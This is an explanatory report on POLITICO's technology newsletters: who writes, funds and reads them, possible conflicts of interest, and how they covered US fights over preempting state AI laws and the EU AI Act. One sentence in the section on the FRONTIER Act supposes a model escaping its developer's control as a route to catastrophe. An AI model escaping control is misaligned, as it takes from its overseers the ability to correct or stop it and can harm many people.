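# POLITICO's technology newsletters and their coverage of AI policy: Digital Future Daily and Morning Tech

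## What are these newsletters, and who writes, pays for and reads them?

POLITICO is an American news company that has covered government and politics since 2007, largely for people who work in or around them. Axel Springer, a German publisher, agreed to buy it in August 2021. The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, put the price at $1 billion. POLITICO's general website is free, but its reporting on technology policy, including AI policy, has reached specialist readers mainly through two email newsletters. Morning Tech is a weekday morning briefing with separate US and European editions. Digital Future Daily is an afternoon newsletter about new technology and political power that began in 2022.

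On 16 September 2026 POLITICO announced a third newsletter, under a new global brand called Decoded by POLITICO. According to Roush (2026), *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, the brand draws on nearly 50 journalists in Washington, Sacramento, London, Brussels and other capitals, and its daily newsletter was to start on 5 October. Brendan Bordelon, Calder McHugh, Christine Mui and Sam Sutton write the newsletter, and Emma Anderson and John Hewitt Jones edit it. Christopher Cadelago runs the wider operation as executive editor for global technology and California. The newsletter had started by 1 December, when POLITICO said it was already previewing another product in it.

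It is unclear whether Decoded replaced Digital Future Daily and Morning Tech or runs beside them. Roush mentions neither title, and there is no known statement from POLITICO about whether they continue. The staffing suggests some kind of merger, since Bordelon used to write the US Morning Tech and Mui has written for Digital Future Daily, but POLITICO reporters often work on several newsletters at once. When POLITICO closed E&E News, its energy and environment site, the same year, it announced that E&E would "no longer operate as a separate brand", in a statement quoted by Blaze News. Without a similar announcement about Digital Future Daily and Morning Tech, descriptions of them are reliable only up to the autumn of 2026.

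### POLITICO Pro and the paid tip sheet

Most of this journalism is part of POLITICO Pro, the company's paid subscription service for people who work on policy. POLITICO (2010) announced Pro in a November press release, calling it the company's largest investment in journalism since its own launch. Pro opened in February 2011 with more than 40 journalists and covered energy, technology and health care. Kim Hart, who had covered technology for *The Washington Post* and *The Hill*, led the technology team. One of her reporters, Tony Romm, was already co-author of Morning Tech, so the newsletter is older than Pro, which later began selling it.

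The trade site Journalism.co.uk's *Politico announces launch date for 'Politico Pro'* lists what the first subscribers got, which was breaking news, instant phone alerts, invitations to private events, and "early-bird" editions of newsletters that everyone else could read later. Other readers waited only hours for those newsletters. The wait grew much longer, apparently in 2020, when POLITICO began moving readers without a Pro subscription from daily to weekly editions of its policy newsletters. MediaPost's *'Politico' Takes Daily Newsletters Weekly For Some Readers* dates the technology newsletter's change to that autumn. Other POLITICO newsletters restrict non-subscribers less. *Shutdown threat weighs on Senate lunches* (2026), an edition of Inside Congress, went to everyone, but only Pro subscribers received the full congressional schedule with it.

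Pro has since grown into a service that more closely resembles a research database with its own newsroom. POLITICO advertises reporting from more than 300 journalists, 22 areas of coverage and dozens of newsletters, and promises subscribers more than three times the content of the free site. Penn Libraries' *POLITICO Pro*, a guide for university users, lists 17 industry sections, four for individual states and one for Canada, also 22 in total. It also lists bill texts, transcripts of congressional hearings, an events calendar and financial summaries for election candidates.

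Morning Tech is a tip sheet, a newsletter of short items for insiders on what is about to happen and who is behind it. Its value depends heavily on timing. POLITICO (2024) sent the US edition of 6 February 2024 at 5:45 a.m., before congressional offices opened. In that edition, the names of members of Congress link to Pro's directory and other links lead to earlier Pro articles, so a subscriber can reach the background to a two-sentence item in a click or two.

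The calendar in the next day's edition, *Onboarding AI into the workplace* (Culhane, 2024), listed a trade association's technology policy summit starting at 1 p.m. The speakers were to include Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a member of the Federal Communications Commission and several senior administration officials. A lobbyist who read the newsletter that morning would know which officials would be at the event that afternoon. Mallory Culhane also gave her own email address and a separate one for calendar entries, because a tip sheet depends on its readers for much of its material.

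Some exclusives come from the same exchange. A legislator's office or a campaign group shows the writer a bill, a letter or a poll before its release. The writer gets an item nobody else has, and the source reaches an audience of specialists at the start of the working day. POLITICO marks such items with the words "First in" and the newsletter's name. POLITICO's *Melania Trump finds Democratic friends* (2025) has one near the top, about two California Democrats who were on the same side as the first lady over deepfakes. This practice lets people with something to promote help decide what looks like news that morning, though readers can allow for that when an item names its source.

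### The titles

| Title | Start | Appears | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Tech (US) | By November 2010 | Weekday mornings | Daily for Pro subscribers |
| Morning Tech (Europe) | Not established | Weekday mornings | Pro Europe subscribers |
| Digital Future Daily | April 2022 | Weekday afternoons | Free |
| California Decoded | Preview in March 2025 | Daily | Pro subscribers |
| Decoded by POLITICO | Due 5 October 2026 | Daily | Not stated at launch |
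| Code & Counsel | Previews by December 2026; separate title due early 2027 | Not stated | Free preview, then Pro or a separate subscription |

The US Morning Tech has changed writers often. *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2019) reprints the staff announcement that Alex Levine was joining from *The New York Times*, where she had written the New York Today newsletter. Bordelon came from *National Journal* and took over on 25 January 2022, according to *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter* (Ahmed, 2022). He stayed about a year. In a memo published by Talking Biz News, Steve Heuser, then global technology editor, praised him for fitting two or three fully developed stories into a single edition, which is more than the form requires. Heuser then moved him to a new beat on the technology industry's influence over American politics.

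Culhane was writing the newsletter by February 2024. *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2025) reported in late October 2025 that Katherine Long would be the next anchor. An anchor does not write every edition. Less than a month later, Gabby Miller had the byline on *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), and the credits listed five colleagues who had helped, including Bordelon and Mui. An edition with one byline is often the work of several people on the technology desk, so readers may need both the byline and the credits to tell who reported an item.

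The European Morning Tech is part of Pro Europe, which POLITICO sells as a separate subscription on the institutions and politics of the European Union. An American company that wants both editions has to pay for both services.

The launch of Digital Future Daily is better documented. Playbook, POLITICO's general political newsletter, announced it on 5 April 2022 with a link to the first edition. That issue of Playbook, *Why Biden's base is in distress* (Lizza and Daniels, 2022), described an afternoon newsletter on the "new digital landscape". Derek Robertson was returning to POLITICO to lead it, and Ben Schreckinger would take over twice a week to write about cryptocurrency and the blockchain. An advertisement further down the same email called it "our morning technology newsletter, re-imagined", even though it was an afternoon publication. POLITICO most likely meant this description for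 free readers, who had lost the daily Morning Tech.

The advertisement promised coverage of how the next wave of technology would change civic and political life, including activism, fundraising, lobbying and legislating. Neither notice mentioned AI, and the only specialism they named was crypto. In a memo published by Talking Biz News, Sudeep Reddy, the global managing editor, called Heuser the newsletter's "architect" and described it as a franchise that POLITICO planned to keep building.

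Robertson remained the main author of Digital Future Daily for at least two years. Mohar Chatterjee worked on it with him, and Mui and Aaron Mak wrote for it later. By 2024 AI could be the lead item even on a day of ordinary campaign news. *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (Robertson 2024) opened with Donald Trump's remarks about AI to Logan Paul, a wrestler and podcast host, and noted that they were among the former president's fullest on the subject. On Fridays the newsletter ran "The Future in Five Questions", an interview with a single guest. In *5 questions for Julius Krein* (Robertson 2024), the guest was the founder of *American Affairs*, a journal that grew out of the economic nationalism of Trump's 2016 campaign. Digital Future Daily could take this slower pace because it did not have to list the day's events.

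The Decoded name came from Technology: California Decoded, a daily Pro newsletter. POLITICO gave readers of its free California Playbook PM a two-week preview of the new newsletter in March 2025, and was still offering trial subscriptions to it in August 2026. Its editor was Emma Anderson, who according to Talking Biz News also helped to coordinate AI reporting between Sacramento, Washington, Brussels and London. Eighteen months after the preview, Decoded had become the name of the global brand, and Anderson was one of its editors. Sutton, another of the brand's writers, previously wrote Morning Money, POLITICO's finance newsletter. *Harty becomes lead author for Politico's "Morning Money" newsletter* (Roush, 2026) reported his move to the economy and technology beat.

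Code & Counsel, the legal offshoot, covers lawsuits, investigations and enforcement actions against technology companies. Andrew Atterbury writes it and Nate Robson edits it. Roush (2026), in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*, reported that it will become a separate product in early 2027. After the free preview ends, Pro subscribers will keep it under their existing plan, and individuals will be able to subscribe to it separately. Cadelago said it was for the lawyers and executives who advise technology companies.

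### Who reads them

POLITICO markets Pro, its paid service, to professionals who want to "navigate and influence the business of government". It says its editors tailor the reporting to government affairs staff, who deal with officials on an organisation's behalf. In 2010 the company cited a survey of "people of influence" in Washington that had found POLITICO the best-read publication on science and technology issues, ahead of *Roll Call*, *CQ* and *National Journal*. That finding comes from a sales announcement and is now sixteen years old. None of these announcements gives a subscriber count for Morning Tech or Digital Future Daily.

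Surviving copies give a rough idea of the audience. The two Morning Tech editions of February 2024 are on the website of Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, and the Inside Congress edition is on a Texas congressman's site. The Saudi Arabia edition survives because an employee of Demand Progress, an advocacy group, forwarded it to himself. These readers are the people the items are about, or people trying to influence them. The copies are too few to show how much of the audience each group makes up, but they are consistent with how POLITICO describes its readers to customers.

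### Who pays

The money comes from subscribers, sponsors and events. Pro's customers are mostly organisations, which buy packages that vary with the features they want. A political quarrel made one large customer's bill public. In February 2025 Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, announced that the agency would not renew its subscriptions to POLITICO and E&E News, and put the saving at $458,919 a year. The Western Journal's *Politico Site Folds a Year After Trump Admin Ended Taxpayer Funding* reports the figure, which covers an entire agency and two products and so doesn't show what a small lobbying firm pays for technology coverage.

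The agency was one target in a wider campaign. That month Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that more than $8 million of taxpayers' money had gone to subsidising POLITICO subscriptions and that the payments would stop. POLITICO's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, replied in a note to readers that the company had never received government grants or subsidies. They wrote that agencies had bought subscriptions through ordinary procurement, like any other work tool.

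POLITICO has the stronger argument on the narrow question, since an agency that pays for a service and receives it has made a purchase. Taxpayers can still fairly ask whether the EPA got half a million dollars' worth of use out of its subscriptions. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, later linked the cancellation to the closure of E&E News in 2026. POLITICO presented the closure as a merger of its energy teams and did not mention revenue. The company was under some strain by then. *POLITICO's Messy Playbook* (Korach, 2026) described a year of staff cuts and departures before Harris gave up daily control of the newsroom that January. But the loss of one contract of that size is weak evidence for why a news site closed more than a year later.

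Sponsors buy the "Presented by" line at the top of an edition and, often, advertisements between the items. Amazon sponsored the Playbook edition that announced Digital Future Daily, and four messages about the company's tuition programme for warehouse staff ran among the news items. Eleven weeks later, Meta sponsored another Playbook edition, *SCOOP* (Daniels and Lizza, 2022). Events also bring in sponsors and partners. In 2022 POLITICO worked with the Milken Institute, a think tank, on a special newsletter about the institute's own conference. The Decoded brand came with a recurring conference series, Decoded Summits, and the first was held in Washington on the day of the announcement.

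### Possible conflicts of interest

POLITICO therefore covers companies with business before Congress, sells them advertising and, in many cases, sells them subscriptions. The sponsor line discloses the advertiser but can be uninformative. In the Morning Tech edition of 20 November 2025, it names the "Don't Break What Works project", but readers have to look elsewhere to learn who finances the project and which bills it opposes. None of the editions described here shows a sponsor altering an item, but reading the newsletters cannot rule out that sponsorship kept POLITICO from pursuing a story.

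Axel Springer also has a direct commercial tie to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through a licensing agreement it announced in December 2023. The agreement let ChatGPT answer users' questions with summaries of articles from Axel Springer's publications, including POLITICO, with links to the originals. It also let OpenAI train its models on the publisher's material, and OpenAI pays for both uses. Technology policy newsletters regularly cover OpenAI's copyright disputes, its lobbying and the laws that would bind it, so POLITICO's reporters write about a company that has paid their owner. The money goes to the parent company and not to the technology desk, so the reporters have less incentive to go easy on OpenAI, but they still have some.

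POLITICO publicly assures Pro customers that its reporters are "non-partisan", which addresses concerns about favoring Democrats or Republicans. But AI policy often divides people along other lines, with developers, safety advocates, copyright holders and state governments on different sides of the same bill. A reporter can be fair to both parties and still hear mostly from the groups that can afford a subscription.

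## How do the US newsletters follow AI bills in Congress and the states?

The US Morning Tech follows AI legislation in short items, most of them prompted by a document that someone involved has just sent, published or leaked. Digital Future Daily tracks bills less and spends more time on the disagreements behind them. Two editions of Morning Tech, from 7 February 2024 and 20 November 2025, illustrate its approach, but they are not a representative sample. They are more than 400 weekdays apart, and the copies come from Senator Hickenlooper, whose letter the first edition reports, and Demand Progress, which had signed a letter reported in the second. Editions preserved this way probably contain more letters than usual.

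### Deepfake bills, February 2024

In January 2024, a robocall with an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire to skip the state's primary. In *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, Culhane (2024) reported that state legislators had proposed 21 bills on AI in campaign communications in the nearly two weeks since the call, bringing the year's total to 39 bills in 27 states. At least 15 legislatures had hearings that month, and the Indiana House had already passed a disclosure bill unanimously.

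The item links to a tracker published by Public Citizen, an advocacy group. Culhane also quoted Ilana Beller, an organiser at the group, who said it was important that states were taking up such bills. Culhane did not mention in the text that the tracker belongs to Beller's employer. Readers should know that a supporter of the bills counted them, though the figures may well be right, since anyone can check a list of bills.

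The item explains well what the bills would do. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that disclosure labels don't stop false material from spreading. He preferred Minnesota's law, which bans deepfakes within 90 days of an election if they are made without the subject's consent and meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result. New York legislators had proposed a similar ban with a 60-day window. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate would have banned deepfakes of federal candidates, but not of state or local ones. Nobody in the item raises the free-speech objection to such bans.

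Morning Tech got three other pieces of news from letters that the senders gave it first. In one, two senators urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to outlaw robocalls that use cloned voices. The other two came from anti-monopoly groups, one on chip subsidies and the other on big companies' investments in AI start-ups. The copy on Hickenlooper's site is the web version for Pro subscribers and has no sponsor line, so it is unclear whether the email had a sponsor.

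The item that stayed relevant longest was about a post by David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, urging Congress to act on AI and avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". Zapolsky had published it early that morning, and Morning Tech went out at 5:49 a.m., so Amazon had probably told POLITICO about it in advance.

Culhane and her colleagues read the post as an early move towards preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, so Congress can expressly bar states by statute from regulating something, and courts can strike down state laws that conflict with existing federal ones. Depending on its wording, a federal law can set a "floor", a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force, or a "ceiling" that stops states from going further. A president can't override state laws by signing an order,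 but can send government lawyers to challenge them or try to attach conditions to federal grants.

The newsletter recalled that after California passed the first state privacy law in 2018, technology companies lobbied Congress for a lighter federal law that would preempt it. They failed, then adapted to state privacy laws and sometimes helped shape them. Culhane and her colleagues predicted that lobbying for a federal AI bill might grow if states began to pass AI laws. The forecast proved correct, and by the summer of 2025 the Senate was voting on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

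### A draft order against state laws, November 2025

Miller opened the edition of 20 November 2025 with the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The prince had raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips, half to the Saudi company Humain and half to G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Most of this came from public announcements. POLITICO added a State Department statement, a comment from the chip company Qualcomm, and comments from two think-tank experts on the security risks. Miller also warned that it was unclear how much of this was new, and noted that Qualcomm had announced its Saudi project in May.

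The state-law story had stronger sourcing because Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained draft documents for an executive order that would direct the Justice Department and other agencies to stop states from regulating AI. A White House official said any discussion was speculation until an official announcement.

Donald Trump had also asked Congress to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. POLITICO relied on two anonymous sources for its coverage of this request. One, close to the House Republican leadership, told Benjamin Guggenheim that the difficulty was getting agreement from "all four corners", meaning the senior members of both parties in both chambers. The other, who knew about the negotiations, said it was "hard to see this coming together".

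The push was already public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, dates the first reports about the defence bill to 17 November. StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, also reported that the administration was considering an order tied to federal grants. Bordelon and Mui added details of what each agency would do, so a state official or lobbyist could start preparing before the order was issued.

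Miller's "First in MT" item covered a letter from more than 250 groups against preemption. One sentence near the end said that two groups that campaign on AI safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, had asked the House majority leader to release the text of the proposed preemption clause.

The Don't Break What Works project sponsored the edition. Its advertisements attack a bill on app stores and identify the project as the work of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA also had a stake in the day's main AI story. That month its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the estimate depends on CCIA's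 own assumptions. CCIA's sponsorship and its stake in the story don't seem to have softened the coverage, since the exclusive went to opponents of preemption and both anonymous sources described obstacles to it.

### How the November reporting held up

Trump signed the order on 11 December. Its official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is close to what POLITICO had described three weeks earlier.

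| What POLITICO reported | What Trump signed |
|---|---|
| An order as soon as 21 November | An order on 11 December |
| An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department | The same, within 30 days |
| A Commerce Department review of "onerous" state laws within 90 days | The same |
| Limits on broadband funds for states with strict rules | Limits on "non-deployment" broadband funds, and possible conditions on other grants |
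| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of whether state requirements violate the FTC Act | An FTC policy statement on when the Act preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs |
| An FCC inquiry into a disclosure standard that would override state laws | The same, after the Commerce review |

The order did not come that Friday, but Miller had written only that it could come "as soon as" then. The FTC's task in the final order also looks different from the one Miller described, either because the White House changed it or because the newsletter had simplified it. Trump's order also asked for a proposal to Congress, with exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Miller's item mentioned neither the proposal nor the exemptions.

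The doubts about Congress were also justified, as it left preemption out of the defence bill. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts at preemption since the order, and none was a statute.

The larger gap in the November item was that it described what the order would do but not whether a president had the legal authority to do it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in December that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order relied mainly on lawsuits and money, which fits Butler's view of its limits. The Justice Department announced its task force in January (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FTC did not propose its policy statement until 1 July, almost four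 months after the order's deadline.

Pressure on the states had some effect before any court ruled. Trump's order had singled out Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had sued. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia's bill on advanced AI died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

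On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for AI that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) found that the framework put the administration in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states. A week later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a rival newsletter, described Republicans in Congress as split over children's safety, copyright and data centres, with no clear way to pass a law.

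Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, when several other AI proposals were already circulating in Congress. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the blocked laws would include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In return, the draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits twice a year.

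Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, then asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan followed up on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar states from adding duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind. General laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI would remain in effect.

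On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. That would give CCIA and other supporters of a single national rulebook much less than they sought. The revised text is not public. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original bill as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless the House and Senate pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws as a class.

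### The NewDEAL exclusive

The NewDEAL Forum, a nonprofit, responded to Trump's order with a report on how state and local governments should use AI, which it gave to the Morning Tech team before anyone else. *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses* (Mak, 2026) included a short item on the report. The forum's network then reposted the item on its own website, where it serves as publicity.

That web page is dated 28 October 2026, but POLITICO published the item in the last three weeks of December 2025. In it, Aaron Mak describes Trump's order of 11 December as already issued and calls Dorcey Applyrs the mayor-elect of Albany, New York. Applyrs took office at the start of January 2026. The October date is probably when someone uploaded the page or moved it to a new site.

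Mak presented the report as a "rebuke" to the order, but that description fits the recommendations Mak listed poorly. They were mostly practical, such as using AI to speed up permits, ease traffic and prevent wildfires, and the one sentence Mak quoted from the report was a warning to governments not to "focus solely on regulation". Calling the report a rebuke gave POLITICO a link to the week's news and NewDEAL a place in a national argument. Mak described NewDEAL as a nonprofit with state officials "among its ranks". The network's site advertises ideas for "how Democrats govern", which a reader judging an attack on a Republican president would want to know.

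### Digital Future Daily and extreme risk

Digital Future Daily has more room for argument, including over whether governments should worry more about future catastrophes or about harm that AI already does. In April 2023 it spent a week on generative AI, which produces text and images, covering subjects from pop music to China and Congress. *5 questions for Fairplay AI's Kareem Saleh* (Chatterjee, 2023) closed the week with an interview about bias. Saleh, whose company sells software that checks lenders' algorithms for discrimination, discussed loans, job interviews and a racially biased tool for predicting reoffending. Saleh also proposed "Fairness-as-a-Service", which is close to what the company sells.

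Extreme risk appears in that edition only as a joke. The "Tweet of the Day" mocked people who want to speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at most mental tasks, before anyone knows how to make it safe. Other editions that week may have treated the subject more seriously.

By November 2023 it was the main story, as the British government gathered politicians and technology companies at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. Robertson (2023) organised the edition *A prism on the AI future* around a contrast between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Kamala Harris, then US vice-president. Sunak feared that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Harris pointed to disinformation and other present harms, and asked, "is that not existential for democracy?" Robertson noted that the summit's declaration covered both kinds of risk, but saw the real contest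 as being over which kind governments would use their limited political capital to address.

Robertson gave the two sides unequal treatment, quoting Harris at length but only paraphrasing Sunak's position as fear of an "AI apocalypse" that drew on "speculation" by some academics and developers. Robertson also quoted Nick Clegg of Meta, who complained that governments' plans did not fit together, and an open letter from advocates of open-source AI who feared that bad rules would entrench big companies. The edition quotes no researcher who believes the extinction risk is real, so a newcomer would learn that Sunak was worried but not why.

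Digital Future Daily's December 2024 edition on the House AI task force report was closer to tracking bills. The task force, which Obernolte chaired, had considered a moratorium on state AI laws and recommended a study instead. The main article gave the most space to free-market analysts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that 2025 could bring an enormous patchwork of state rules. He was right at least about the volume, as CCIA later counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

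The coverage mentioned present harms only briefly, citing the American Civil Liberties Union's approval of the report's caution on privacy and civil rights. Most of the other comments came from a software trade group and Obernolte, and nobody raised catastrophic risk. That subject came up elsewhere that month in a round-up of the year's interviews, in which Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, dismissed comparisons between AI and nuclear bombs.

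### What the two formats catch and miss

There is no known independent assessment of how either newsletter covers AI. The closest substitute is how other specialists use POLITICO's reporting. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of Anthropic's strategy in the states on an interview that one of the company's lobbyists gave to POLITICO. The interview suggests that POLITICO has good access, but it doesn't show how complete the coverage is.

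In these editions, Morning Tech was strongest on early information. Its readers saw the outline of the executive order three weeks before Trump signed it. But the November 2025 edition names no state AI laws. It reports that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI and that more than 250 groups objected, but it doesn't explain what Colorado or California required, which a lobbyist would already have known. The February 2024 edition explained Minnesota's deepfake ban, so a tip sheet does have room for this kind of detail.

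Digital Future Daily gave readers a better sense of why people disagreed, but much depended on its choice of guests. In these three editions, the people who spoke at length about AI were mostly politicians, company representatives and policy analysts. Researchers who study catastrophic risk were missing, even from the edition about a safety summit.

It has also become harder to leave bills to one newsletter and ideas to the other. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, escaping its developer's control. A reporter who covers the bill's preemption clause now has to explain what the states were trying to prevent.

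## How does the European Morning Tech cover the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024 and applied in stages. It bans a few uses, puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as software for hiring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. POLITICO's Brussels reporters cover it in the European Morning Tech, in other Pro services and on the free website. Most Morning Tech items are visible only to Pro Europe subscribers. Other publications often cite POLITICO's reporting on the Act but rarely specify whether it came from Morning Tech.

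In spring 2025, Morning Tech reported that 62 members of the European Parliament had questioned the European Commission about Hungary's possible use of facial recognition to identify people at Pride events. Pieter Haeck, a senior technology reporter at POLITICO Europe, advertised the item on social media as "Exclusive, in Morning Tech". It resembles the US edition's "First in" items. Haeck and a colleague also wrote about Hungary's plan on the free website, and he called it the first real test of the EU's AI rules. The AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for matters such as terrorist threats, so whether the ban applies depends largely on whether Hungary's system works live or on recordings.

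Many of Haeck's exclusives went to Pro subscribers first, and he announced one article as "now free to read" for everyone else.

### Why leaks matter in Brussels

An EU law starts with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each agree their own position. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed three-way talks, called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must approve any compromise.

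The negotiators work from a table with four columns, three for the institutions' versions and one for the draft agreement. The institutions don't routinely publish the table during the talks, but large companies can still follow the talks closely. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Meta had sent governments its own 134-page table, with Meta's preferred wording in the fourth column.

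The group also argued that Microsoft had inside knowledge. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October 2023 asked for rules on only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. This evidence is weaker than the group suggests, because Google had made a similar request in early September. But a small organisation without a team of lobbyists has few ways to learn what is in the fourth column. If it can afford the subscription, a leaked draft in a newsletter gives it some of the information that the best-connected companies already have.

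### The fight over general-purpose models, 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the underlying models. After ChatGPT came out, Parliament wanted duties for "foundation models", which developers can adapt to many tasks. Companies and several governments resisted. POLITICO reported that the US government had sent European policymakers a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic document, in August 2023 with suggested edits to the law. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites that report, one edit would have required the experts who check models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

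In November, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting after France and Germany opposed the planned rules. In a joint paper circulated on 18 November, the two countries and Italy asked for a code of conduct instead, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

POLITICO quoted an unnamed member of Parliament who called this "a declaration of war", and suggested that the dispute could sink the whole Act. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* repeated the quotation without naming a newsletter. A quotation from one angry, anonymous politician is weak evidence of how close the law came to failing. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, gave better evidence on the record. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on the day of the walkout he would have put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock,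 AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that included binding rules for general-purpose models. Four days later, the free newsletter Digital Future Daily explained the law in *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law* (Robertson, 2023), an interview with Gian Volpicelli, a POLITICO reporter who had followed it since 2021. The day before, Volpicelli had written an article for Pro subscribers about changes still under discussion, including on facial recognition and generative models. Robertson's edition gives only a sentence or two of that article.

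Volpicelli explained the politics well. Members of Parliament faced an election in June 2024 and could not tell voters that their AI law left out ChatGPT, while France, Germany and Italy worried about holding back innovation. He said the negotiators had replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI with systemic risk". He also listed possible tests for that label, including computing power, the number of business users and the range of areas where people could use a model.

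Euractiv, a rival Brussels outlet, had already seen a compromise text with more exact terms. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised Euractiv's report on 7 December. A model would automatically count as systemic if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and officials could add others based on criteria such as their number of business users. The text also exempted open-source models from most of the duties, which Volpicelli didn't mention. Article 51 of the final Act keeps the 10²⁵ threshold, though a developer can argue that its model should not count. Volpicelli's list was broadly right, but it left out the threshold, which a company would need to find out whether the rules covered its model.

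Robertson's edition also wrongly says that Spain held the presidency of the European Council, the summit of national leaders. Spain was chairing the Council of the EU, where governments negotiate laws.

Volpicelli warned that Paris did not consider the fight over. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, POLITICO later reported that France and Germany were concerned about transparency duties for general-purpose models, and that Italy and Austria also favoured lighter rules. All 27 governments still endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024).

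Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's technology editor, had already published the full 892-page negotiating table on 22 January. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that an adviser in Parliament then posted a 258-page version without the earlier drafts. Bertuzzi's leak was probably the most useful of the negotiation for specialists, and it came from a competitor of POLITICO and was free to read.

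### Reporting from both sides of the Atlantic

In a 2024 POLITICO article on the international contest over AI rules, Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues describe a G7 meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. Věra Jourová, then the EU's top technology envoy, was there to promote the AI Act, with its bans and large fines. Nathaniel Fick, the Biden administration's senior digital diplomat, promoted a lighter system based mostly on voluntary commitments and existing laws.

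Both envoys spoke to POLITICO on the record, but the details of their private meetings come from unnamed people, including two who had met Fick. A Western diplomat said that Washington "wasn't going to let Brussels get its way". A newsroom in only one of the two capitals would have found it harder to report both campaigns. The sources are more useful on what each envoy argued than on whether they persuaded anyone.

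The account is less careful about the law itself. It describes social scoring, which the Act bans, as algorithms "tracking people's movements". The ban in Article 5 instead covers rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment.

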